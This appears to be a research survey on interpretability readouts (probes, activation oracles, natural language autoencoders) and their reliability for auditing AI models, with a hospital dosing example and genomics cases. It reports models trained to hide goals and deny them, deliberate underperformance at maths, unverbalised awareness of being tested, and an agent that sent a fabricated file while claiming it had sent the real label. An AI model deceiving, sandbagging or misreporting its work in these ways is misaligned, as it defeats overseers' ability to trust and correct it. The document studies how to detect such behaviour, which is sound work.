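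The direction also added very little to predictions of how many points the agent had still to collect, well short of the 10% contribution the researchers had required. Causal tests gave mixed results. Pushing the activations along the direction changed 3.8% of the agent's moves, while equally strong pushes in unrelated directions changed at most 1%. But removing the direction barely reduced the difference between the agent's responses to good and bad announcements (from 0.313 to 0.303 on the researchers' scale). A direction can thus be used to steer a model that hardly relies on it. Further training in the maze made the agent rely more on the direction, which also became a much better predictor of points, but the readings still depended on the announcement.

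### Descriptions in plain English

A free-text readout contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders learn to describe activations in two stages. In the warm-up, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and notes what a language model would be attending to where each snippet breaks off. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of the target model to write such notes from an activation vector, and another to produce the vector from the notes. They acknowledge that the warm-up builds in unknown biases.

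The second stage drops the notes and uses reinforcement learning to reward the describing copy according to how close the rebuilt vector is to the original. The rebuilt vectors account for about 30–40% of the variance in the originals after the warm-up and 60–80% by the end of training.

False details can survive this training because the reward depends only on the rebuilt vector. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also worsened the rebuilt vector more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this is a weak test of any single claim.

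Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the assertions in their descriptions. For a sentence that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave his full name first as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. Even so, a separate model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. The descriptions evidently contain a lot of information, mixed with invented detail.

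The 76–93% figure may overstate the errors, because an activation can encode a prediction about text that hasn't appeared yet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training, while Lek and colleagues saw it rise as the rebuilt vectors improved. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since reduced the number of false claims but report that prolonged training can make the descriptions worse for some auditing tasks.

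The descriptions also may not go beyond the text that the model has just read. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Anurin's finding that the open versions largely summarise their input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, earlier methods of this kind gave no information that another model couldn't get directly from the input.

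### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The claim that matters most to auditors is that a model has recognised a safety test, and they can't check it against any text. Models sometimes do recognise tests, and may behave better because of it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without prompting fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who read only what the models wrote during the tests would have concluded that awareness was falling.

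Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no record of what Opus 4.6 actually believed, so they looked for nomological evidence by checking whether their readout changed when the belief should change. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested in that transcript if any description referred to a test.

They first compared tests with ordinary use. The readout marked two internal coding sessions (4%) as aware, and both were about designing tests. Its rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. They also steered the model's activations towards or away from "this is a test", and the readings rose and fell accordingly. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. The readings fell or stayed the same in every case, though several differences were within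 noise.

This is decent evidence that the readout responds to something connected with testing. It is weaker evidence that the readout measures belief, because the comparison with ordinary use and the realistic rewrites both change the text, and a readout that responded only to exam-like wording would pass both. Steering leaves the text unchanged, but the readout might respond to the added vector whether or not the vector changed what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the readings aren't calibrated, so a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the readout showed less awareness of being tested than the model stated openly.

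In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (November 2026) built a model that labels its own awareness of being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most talk of testing from the model's written reasoning. The model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and to 0.1% when the prompt said this was not an evaluation.

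The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, using readouts built on the original model. Across four benchmarks, the best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661, and the best activation oracle reading had 0.632. The Jacobian Lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, had 0.717. These are the best of many attempts, so a typical reading would do worse. On one benchmark, every method was close to chance.

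Donnelly and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, and their sign mostly tracks exam-like questions, not suspicion about the purpose of a request. Their results are also compatible with Anthropic's finding that average readings differ between groups of transcripts, because averages can differ even if the readout is often wrong about individual transcripts. Someone arguing with an auditor over one conversation needs the reading for that conversation to be right, and so far the evidence that individual readings are accurate is poor.

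### Oracles that already know the answer

An activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, has an additional weakness. It is itself a capable language model, so it can answer without using the activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 on topics that Qwen avoids, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. In 5 of 9 trials, the oracle recognised that the model was withholding information. It did so in 7 of 9 trials when its input contained no activations. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it already had the relevant facts.

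Oracles can also seem to read a hidden state when they are only recovering nearby words. To test for this, the researchers gave Qwen logic puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact, and gave the oracle activations from words that were identical in both versions. If the oracle were reading the model's confusion, its answers should have differed, but it gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and identified the missing fact at most once. In a separate arithmetic test, it predicted the same few numbers whatever the problem was.

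The oracles were of some use. When the researchers shifted Qwen's activations slightly towards pirates, the oracle mentioned the sea and its wonders before anything about pirates appeared in the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the same work, recommends always running the oracle without activations for comparison. At the hospital, an oracle that calls a dose wrong may be drawing on its own knowledge of pharmacology. If so, the overseer gets a second opinion from a similar model and learns nothing about the model that gave the answer.

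### Checking one disputed reading

When the probe flags the antibiotic dose and the pharmacist approves it, the overseer can ask an engineer to run checks on that reading. The engineer has to keep the probe fixed throughout the checks. In one comparison, Jayabahu retrained a probe for a new prompt and got an AUROC of 0.080, while the original probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes were perfect on the ally conversations used to validate them.

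One test is to negate the answer. If the probe scores "the correct dose is 400 mg" as false, it should score "the correct dose is not 400 mg" as true. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) adds a useful control by replacing "not" with a meaningless string such as "ttt". If the score changes just as much, the probe is reacting to the extra word rather than its meaning.

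The engineer can paraphrase the claim by writing the dose in grams, spelling out the number or reordering the sentence. None of this changes whether the dose is right, so the score should stay on the same side of the threshold.

The next check is to change a detail that doesn't affect which dose is correct, such as the ward or the drug's brand name, but not the patient's kidney function. Removing the pharmacist's note is also worthwhile if the model has seen it. Klein's measure helps to judge the size of any change in the probe's score by comparing it with the gap between a wrong dose and a right one. Suppose the flagged answer scores 3.0 before the probe converts the score to a probability, the threshold is 1.5, and a dose that everyone accepts would score −1.0. If replacing the brand name with the generic one lowers the score to 0.6, the flag disappears, and the name accounts for 2.4 of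 the 4.0 points between the two doses. A few harmless changes of wording show how much the score normally varies.

The hospital can also run these edits on its past flags to find out how often a stable flag is correct. Of its 125 flags, 80 were correct. If 90 flags remained after the edits and 72 of those were correct, a stable flag would be right 80% of the time. Only 8 of the 35 unstable flags, or 23%, would be correct.

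The engineer can push the model's activations along the probe's direction, then remove that direction, and see whether the recommended dose changes. She can compare the results with those from pushes of the same size in random directions. If the readout is free text, she can edit the description instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Claude planning a rhyme, converted the difference into a change to the activations, and got Claude to change its rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld regard this kind of test as direct evidence about what an internal state does.

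How much a failed intervention matters depends on the overseer's question. A direction that the model never uses can still predict wrong doses, just as a rash can reveal an infection without causing the fever. The overseer can therefore keep using the flag to check whether a dose is safe, provided the flag has a good record. But if she wants to know whether the model recommended a dose that it took to be wrong, a flag based on something the model doesn't use is weak evidence against an auditor who says the model made an honest mistake.

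## How often readouts are right where the truth can be checked

Checking a single flag is worth an engineer's time only if readouts of that kind are right reasonably often. To measure how often they are right, researchers need cases where someone knows the truth independently of the readout. For claims about a model, they usually create these cases by training the model to have a secret. For claims about the world, they can compare the readout with experts' records or, better, with a laboratory measurement.

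### One denial from two models

One of the strongest results for a readout of a model's own state comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues (October 2026). They used three kinds of evidence for a belief, each for a different part of the study.

The training set relies on evidence in the conversation itself. If a tool returns one result and the model reports another, anyone who reads the transcript can label the falsehood. The label stays the same whichever model processes the text, so large training sets are easy to build. The FIBS set (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) has 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a knowing falsehood. About three quarters of the transcripts take a conversation from an existing dataset and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by an honest or dishonest reply. That reply can be a lie after a truthful first answer or a confession after a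 false one, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting false first answers. Based on an AI judge's check, about 0.7% of the labels are wrong.

For one test, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions ten times each under neutral conditions and kept those it always answered with the same letter. They then told it that the answer key marked a different letter. If the model switched and claimed it would have given the same answer without the key, they counted the claim as a lie.

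Another test checked readouts against what models must have learned in training. It used eight models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One invents citations when answering questions about AI safety.

Two of these models gave matching denials of a hidden goal, but only one was lying. An expert who saw only the text would have had to guess which one, but the probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

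The lying model also provides a control. Its instructions label the user as an enterprise or free customer. When enterprise customers ask about AI chips, it steers them towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and it denies having any such goal. It doesn't promote Bird Labs to free customers, so the same denial is true with them. At a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free customers. The word "enterprise" alone can't explain this difference, because the honest answers used to set the threshold also came from conversations with enterprise customers.

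The set-up is still far from an AI system that has developed a secret aim of its own. The researchers chose the goals and trained the models to deny them. They also kept only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed the goal. They deleted that reasoning before running the probe on the transcript, but this doesn't undo the selection. A model that conceals an aim without writing it down might have quite different activations.

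The eight models' AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to almost 1.00, with a median of 0.91. The lowest was for a model trained to do badly on purpose at maths questions in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has this goal when nothing in the conversation brings it up. When they showed it one of its own deliberately bad answers first, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They may be right, but auditors should be wary of this kind of argument, because if every lie that a probe misses counts as a missing belief, no result could show that the probe is wrong.

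A less artificial test used the false answers that models developed in China sometimes give about politically sensitive subjects, rather than falsehoods trained into a model for research. The probes separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. But an AI judge supplied the labels, and the researchers discarded the 81–92% of answers that it didn't rate as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful. The truthful answers also came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so the probes might partly be detecting which question was asked.

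### An earlier negative result

Seven of the eight hidden-goal models came from Cooney and colleagues, who had found in June 2026 that probes did poorly on them and on similar models. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe built using Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method scored 0.85 when a prompt told the models to lie, but 0.52 on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues' own probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

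Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original probe. With the discrepancy corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate, so the 95–99% reported in 2025 looks too high.

Later probes did better on the same models. In the closest comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' probe, though the newer probe read transcripts with the reasoning left in. Roughly half the gap or more comes from reading six layers and many tokens instead of one layer and one token. Hollinsworth and colleagues haven't separated the other causes, which could include the larger training set and different test questions. The improvement is real progress, but it also shows that results depend heavily on the probe's design, so an overseer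 can't assume that one probe works on trained liars because another did.

The FIBS probes also did well at monitoring AI agents that pursued a hidden task alongside their assigned work. In one set of tests, the probes had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best AI monitor that read only the agents' actions.

### Why a high AUROC can go with few catches

The older probe in Cooney and colleagues' study had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars, although its balanced accuracy was close to guessing. It usually scored lies higher than honest answers, but the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary chat, and that threshold barely separated the two.

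Gao's test on AgentDojo showed that thresholds matter even when the ranking is good. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, and put them under pressure, for instance by corrupting a file. In one run, an agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. An AI judge compared each agent's reports with the log of what the agent had seen and done.

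A probe for false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on these runs. But at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 7 of the 37 runs that contained a false claim (18.9%). It caught 21 at a 2% rate and all 37 at a 5% rate.

These figures are consistent. If we plot the share of lies caught against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, the AUROC is the area under the curve. The strip between false-positive rates of 0 and 1% is only a hundredth of the total width, so a probe that catches nothing there loses at most 0.01 of AUROC. Joining the reported points with straight lines gives

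0.0009 + 0.0038 + 0.0235 + 0.95 ≈ 0.978,

where the last term covers every false-positive rate above 5%. Nearly all of the score comes from thresholds that a busy overseer would never use. The false-positive rate here applies to each turn of an agent's work. With 10,000 harmless turns a day, the threshold that catches every lie would raise about 500 false alarms. The strictest one would raise about 100, and miss four lies in five.

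With only 37 positive cases, the true catch rate at the strictest threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. A more basic limitation is that Zhang and colleagues ran transcripts written by Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. Their probe therefore can't have used anything inside Gemini that didn't appear in the transcript.

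### What activations add to the answer

If another model's activations can support such a good ranking, the original model's activations may not be so special. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* on the question of whether a hint had changed a model's answer, which doesn't depend on any theory of belief. They asked models for moral judgments on stories from an online forum, with and without a hint about the answer the user favoured. If a model gave the favoured answer only when it saw the hint, the hint had changed its answer.

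Monitors trained to detect this from the activations of the original run reached AUROCs of 0.96–0.98 across four models. Others were trained on activations from the same model as it reprocessed an altered version of the conversation, for example with everything packed into a single message. The original activations' overall advantage over the best alternative was at most 0.014, but it was larger for cases where paraphrasing the story changed the model's behaviour. For most purposes, then, an auditor who has the model and the transcript loses little if nobody saved the activations.

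A much simpler measure also predicted the effect of the hint well, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.96. Before a model writes a word, it computes a score for each word it could write, and the measure is the gap between the scores for the two possible answers.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that this gap explains much of what looks like hidden knowledge. They tested a very small Qwen3 model on 1,200 logic problems, in which it had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The right answer was YES for half of them, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, so the model appeared to encode the right answer without giving it.

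Most of that information had reached the output. The model always wrote YES because its score for YES was always higher than its score for NO, but the gap was larger when the conclusion was valid (AUROC 0.887). Villuri and colleagues replaced the usual cut-off of zero for this gap with a number fitted on other problems, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Including four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect.

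| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a corrected cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the YES–NO gap | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's written answers look worse than the middle model's partly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's advantage over the output scores shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models grew. On the 82 problems that the middle model got wrong, a probe gave the right verdict 63% of the time.

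When the models had to write their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness about as well as the probes, or better. These were small models working on artificial problems, so the exact figures won't carry over to a hospital, but the comparison between probes and visible output will. Before the overseer concludes that a probe reveals something the model's outputs don't, she should check whether the output probabilities would have flagged the same problem.

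*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined disagreements between probes and two models that are now long out of date. The probes were more accurate on all three sets of questions, by less than one percentage point in some cases and by more than 20 in another. But most disagreements arose where the probe or the model was unsure, and on two of the three sets, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration rather than from confident knowledge that the model had withheld, although several researchers had suggested by 2023 that models "lie" when a probe gives a better answer than the model does.

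Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether output probabilities can reveal a model's lies. They added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of "No" and "Yes". These ranked lies above honest denials about as well as the probe did, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for both, even though researchers had trained the hidden-goal models to deny their goals. The table gives the share of lies each method caught at a 2% false-positive rate.

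| Hidden behaviour | Probe | Model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Steers enterprise customers to Bird Labs | 94% | 89% |
| Assumes that the user is a woman | 48% | 74% |
| Gives uncritical praise to Anthropic researchers | 42% | 7% |
| Promotes itself over other models | 17% | 43% |
| Does badly on purpose at maths in English | 5% | 6% |
| Median of all eight models | 40% | 39% |

In most of these models, either method would miss more than half of the lies at that threshold. So when an auditor suspects a hidden goal and the probe doesn't flag one, that is weak evidence against her suspicion. Activations did help on the politically sensitive questions, where the probes' AUROC was at least 0.98 in all but the smallest Qwen model, while the AUROC of the Qwen models' own probabilities ranged from 0.70 to 0.96.

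A probe can also be right about something that doesn't answer the overseer's question. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. A probe detected the corrupted step with an AUROC above 0.98, while the best output-based uncertainty measure reached 0.69. But the same probe was no better than chance at predicting whether the corruption would make the final answer wrong (0.47–0.53). Having the models redo the corrupted step made the probe fire much less often but didn't improve the final answers.

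The same thing could happen in the hospital. Suppose a patient's notes give the wrong weight and a probe detects the inconsistency, but the dose of this drug doesn't depend on weight. The pharmacist is right to approve the dose, even though the probe is right about the notes. An overseer who had validated the probe only on corrupted notes would have no evidence about how often its flags mean a wrong dose.

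### When the record is the experts' own

Some models learn from data that people only partly understand, such as DNA. A readout from one of these models may contradict what experts have recorded about a gene or a disease. Most tests of such readouts use those same records as the ground truth, so they would mark a readout wrong even if the records were mistaken.

Suppose experts have classified 1,000 gene variants as harmful or harmless, and 50 of the classifications are wrong. A probe that reproduces every classification scores 100% against the record but is right about only 95% of the variants, while a probe that is right about every variant scores 95%. Anyone who chooses the probe that agrees more with the record will choose the worse one, which is the same advantage the human simulator has. A probe can't easily learn the experts' random slips, but it can learn a mistaken rule that they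 all apply, and held-out records will contain the same mistake.

A high score against the record therefore shows only that the probe agrees with experts. Determining which is right when the probe and the experts disagree requires a measurement that doesn't depend on the experts' opinion.

#### Gene variants

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, worked with the Mayo Clinic to train a probe on the activations of Evo 2, a neural network trained on DNA from all domains of life. The probe predicts whether a change in a person's DNA causes disease. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* reports an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants from ClinVar, a public database of variants and their effects on health. It also reports 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which weren't in the probe's training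 data.

Evo 2's training data included no human genetic variation, so the model can't have memorised ClinVar's classifications, but the probe was fitted to them. Geneticists also consider how well evolution has preserved a stretch of DNA, and Evo 2 learns from the same patterns, so both could make the same error. About 2 million of ClinVar's 4.2 million variants are classified as of uncertain significance, so the probe can't be scored on them, even though these are the cases where a prediction would be most useful.

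Laboratory data are a stronger test than ClinVar because they are independent of it, except where experts have already used them to classify variants. In a deep mutational scan, researchers make many altered versions of a gene and measure how well each one works. Goodfire reports that the probe transfers to scans of four genes, including BRCA1 and BRCA2, which are linked to breast cancer, but its announcement gives no figures.

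Even a close match between the probe and a scan wouldn't show which is right when the probe and ClinVar disagree. If they agree on 97% of a gene's variants, the scan could match the probe well overall while supporting ClinVar on nearly all of the other 3%. A better test would count how often the scan supports each of the two on only the variants where they disagree. Geneticists would still have to show that the damaged protein causes illness, for instance by checking whether relatives who carry the variant fall ill. Goodfire describes the probe's predictions as hypotheses that need experimental validation.

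#### Missing protein labels

Protein databases have gaps as well as errors. A protein may lack a label only because no curator has examined it closely. Simon and Zou's *InterPLM* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a language model for proteins, and found features that match labels in Swiss-Prot, a database that experts curate by hand. One feature responds to the Nudix box, a short pattern shared by a family of enzymes. It also responded strongly to a protein that Swiss-Prot did not label as having a Nudix box.

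That counts as a false alarm when scored against Swiss-Prot. But InterPro, a database that detects such patterns automatically, listed the pattern in this protein, which suggests that the Swiss-Prot entry was incomplete. InterPro and ESM-2 both work from protein sequences, so they could make the same mistake. A biochemist could settle the question by altering the key amino acids and testing whether the enzyme still works.

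#### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

In the Alzheimer's case, the company Prima Mente had a model, Pleiades, that processes the DNA fragments dying cells release into the blood. It built a classifier on Pleiades to detect the disease, using samples from 81 people, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to find the nine features the classifier mainly relied on. All nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This readout differed from what researchers expected, because earlier research had pointed to methylation, a chemical marking on DNA, as the likely signal.

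To test whether that claim about the model also held for patients, Goodfire built a simple classifier that used only fragment lengths, without Pleiades. On 25 people from a separate group, its AUROC was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95), compared with 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79) for a classifier based on methylation. The intervals overlap widely, so 25 people are too few to show that fragment length is the better signal. The classifier that combined fragment length with the older signals was at chance on people with Parkinson's disease (0.51), which is some evidence that it doesn't just detect any brain disease.

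Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease. For example, laboratories may have handled the patients' blood differently from the controls'. Studying larger groups and handling every sample identically would test this. The clinical diagnoses are also fallible, so if the classifier flags someone diagnosed as healthy, it might be wrong, or the person might have early disease that no doctor has noticed. Brain scans for the proteins that build up in Alzheimer's disease, or several years of follow-up, would help distinguish the two. None of these checks requires trusting a reading of Pleiades, because the claim is now about the length of DNA fragments, which a laboratory can measure directly.

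## Calibration when the subject matter changes

A probe's good record on past answers helps the overseer only if it carries over to the answer in dispute. Most test results come from examples much like the probe's training data, while a hospital's questions keep changing. Doctors ask about new drugs, paste in longer records and type in shorthand. The probe can then become worse at telling wrong answers from right ones, or it can still rank them well while a given score no longer corresponds to the same chance of error.

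### What a score of 0.9 means

A probe is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. In symbols,

P(Y = 1 | s = p) = p

for every value of p, where s is the probe's score and Y is 1 if the answer is wrong. Of all the answers that score 0.9, nine in ten should be wrong.

Calibration is a different property from ranking. Squaring every score would keep the answers in the same order and leave the AUROC unchanged, but it would turn 0.9 into 0.81. A probe that gave every answer a score of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated in a hospital where 10% of answers are wrong, but it couldn't distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones.

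The usual measure is expected calibration error. Engineers sort the answers into bands by score, take the gap between the average score and the share of wrong answers in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. Suppose the hospital's probe flags scores above 0.82, and its 1,000 past answers look like this:

| Score | Answers | Average score | Share wrong | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
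|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 0.10 to 0.82 | 375 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.090 |
| Above 0.82 | 125 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.033 |

The calibration error is about 0.14. The score bands are in the right order, but the band with an average score of 0.90 has a 64% chance of error.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that this measure depends on the choice of bands and can be substantially biased. The measure can also make a useless probe look good, since the probe that always outputs 0.10 has an error of zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, avoids this problem. Lower Brier scores are better. The constant probe's is 0.090, and the hospital's probe's is 0.079 if every answer gets its band's average score.

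Engineers can correct a probe's calibration without retraining it by adjusting its outputs to fit labelled examples. Platt scaling takes the probe's raw total z and fits two numbers, a and b, so that σ(az + b) matches the labels as well as possible. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can correct more complicated distortions, but it can also fit noise. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that a simple rescaling can be more stable when labels are few. Neither method makes a poor ranking good, and Platt scaling with a positive a does not change the order of the answers.

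The labels have to come from the setting where the hospital will use the probe. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a repair that divides every raw score by one fitted constant, on models that classify satellite images. Fitting the constant on clear images left the calibration error on cloudy ones essentially unchanged, at 0.400 before and 0.403 after.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a probe that predicts whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The probe's calibration error was 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Its accuracy was 14% at the old threshold but 87% at a threshold chosen for the new data, so the activations still contained the information. Dividing the scores by a constant couldn't have helped, because that never moves a score across the midpoint.

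### Medical questions in four styles

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) is the closest test to the hospital's situation. The researchers paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's abbreviated notes and internet slang. This gave 4,000 texts with known labels.

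Mishra and colleagues gave each text to four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and asked whether the answer was medically correct. They trained linear probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100, where the AUROC averaged 0.775. They then changed one thing at a time.

| What changed | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
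| Exam collection: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Exam collection: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Clinical notes were the hardest style for all four models, which is a problem for hospital use. Training on a mixture of styles recovered about 0.06 of the AUROC lost on the three non-textbook styles. On 84 questions written by members of the public, the probes for the two larger models still reached 0.70 and 0.68, while those for the smaller models reached only 0.61 and 0.54.

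A probe trained on seven specialties worked nearly as well on eight others, but some specialties were consistently harder. The average AUROC ranged from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology (kidney medicine).

On MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions, the probes' AUROC was only 0.52–0.60. Mishra and colleagues tried to find the reason by ruling out alternatives. Rewriting 100 of these questions as MedQA-style case descriptions made no difference (0.559 against 0.561). Differences in style and specialty would together account for a loss of at most 0.15, even if their effects added up. The remaining explanation is how each collection was put together, most plausibly how its wrong answers were written. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probe's signal depends on the structure of the dataset as well as on medical knowledge.

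This is a reasonable inference, but they didn't test the wrong answers directly. Such structure is easy to build into a dataset by accident. In the rewritten MedQA texts, correct answers tended to be longer than wrong ones, so a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.60–0.77. On the original MedMCQA questions, it was close to chance.

Calibration was poor even where the ranking remained good. The raw scores had an average calibration error of 0.341 across the 16 combinations of model and style. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135 and isotonic regression to 0.234, probably because the more flexible method overfitted a small sample. Scores with an error below 0.05 are well calibrated by a common rule of thumb, and only one of the 16 combinations met that threshold after Platt scaling.

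One statistics question illustrates the limits of recalibration. The probe gave the wrong answer a 100% chance of being correct and the right answer 0.3%. Platt scaling changed these to a less certain 80% and 25%, but the wrong answer still had the higher probability.

### Thresholds that don't carry over

The best cut-off for Llama-3-8B in the medical study was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for slang. Mishra and colleagues picked these cut-offs using the test answers, so part of the variation is noise, but no single cut-off would have suited all four styles.

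In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) distinguish more clearly between the effects on ranking and on thresholds. They built readouts that score whether a case complies with a written rule, in 20 areas such as data protection and finance, and tested each readout on every other area. Ranking barely changed, with average AUROC falling from 0.952 to 0.943, but calibration error after Platt scaling rose from 0.023 to 0.156. A threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate typically produced a rate of 7% in other areas, but roughly 26–31% or more in the worst twentieth of pairings.

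The ranking may have carried over so well because the readout didn't depend on the rules. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from the text or swapped it for another, accuracy stayed the same. Their readout seems to detect a general impression of wrongdoing, so it doesn't help settle a dispute about what a particular rule requires.

A probe's ranking and threshold can also fail together. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on XSTest. Its 450 prompts include harmless questions that deliberately use alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. On another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes' default threshold of 0.5 flagged 29–42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes' AUROC also fell from 0.88–0.93 on XSTest to 0.67–0.84,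 so a better threshold would have solved only part of the problem.

In a separate check, Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. That threshold caught only 19–34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, which scored lower. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

Replacing the model affected the ranking much less. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to a successor model, which the developer had trained further on another model's reasoning. The changes in AUROC on OR-Bench ranged from −0.015 to +0.042, but the share of benign but alarming prompts that the probes flagged rose to 38–68%. So if the hospital's supplier updates the AI system, a reassuring AUROC doesn't show that the old threshold still works.

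A carefully set threshold can still produce too many false alarms when the subject matter changes. In Gao's test on AgentDojo, thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% gave rates of 18.7–20% on new cases. For one probe, Gao calculated about a 0.2% chance of a rate that high if the new cases had come from the same distribution as the old ones.

### Very long inputs

Google DeepMind faced a different kind of change, in prompt length, when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes training the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones took 22 times the resources. The researchers then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request placed among files of ordinary code.

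A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, because averaging dilutes the scores of the harmful tokens. Suppose each of the 300 tokens in a harmful request scores +4 and every other token scores −1. The average is +0.5 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but −0.998 in one of 900,000, almost the same as for harmless code. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, had the same problem and missed 88% of the long attacks.

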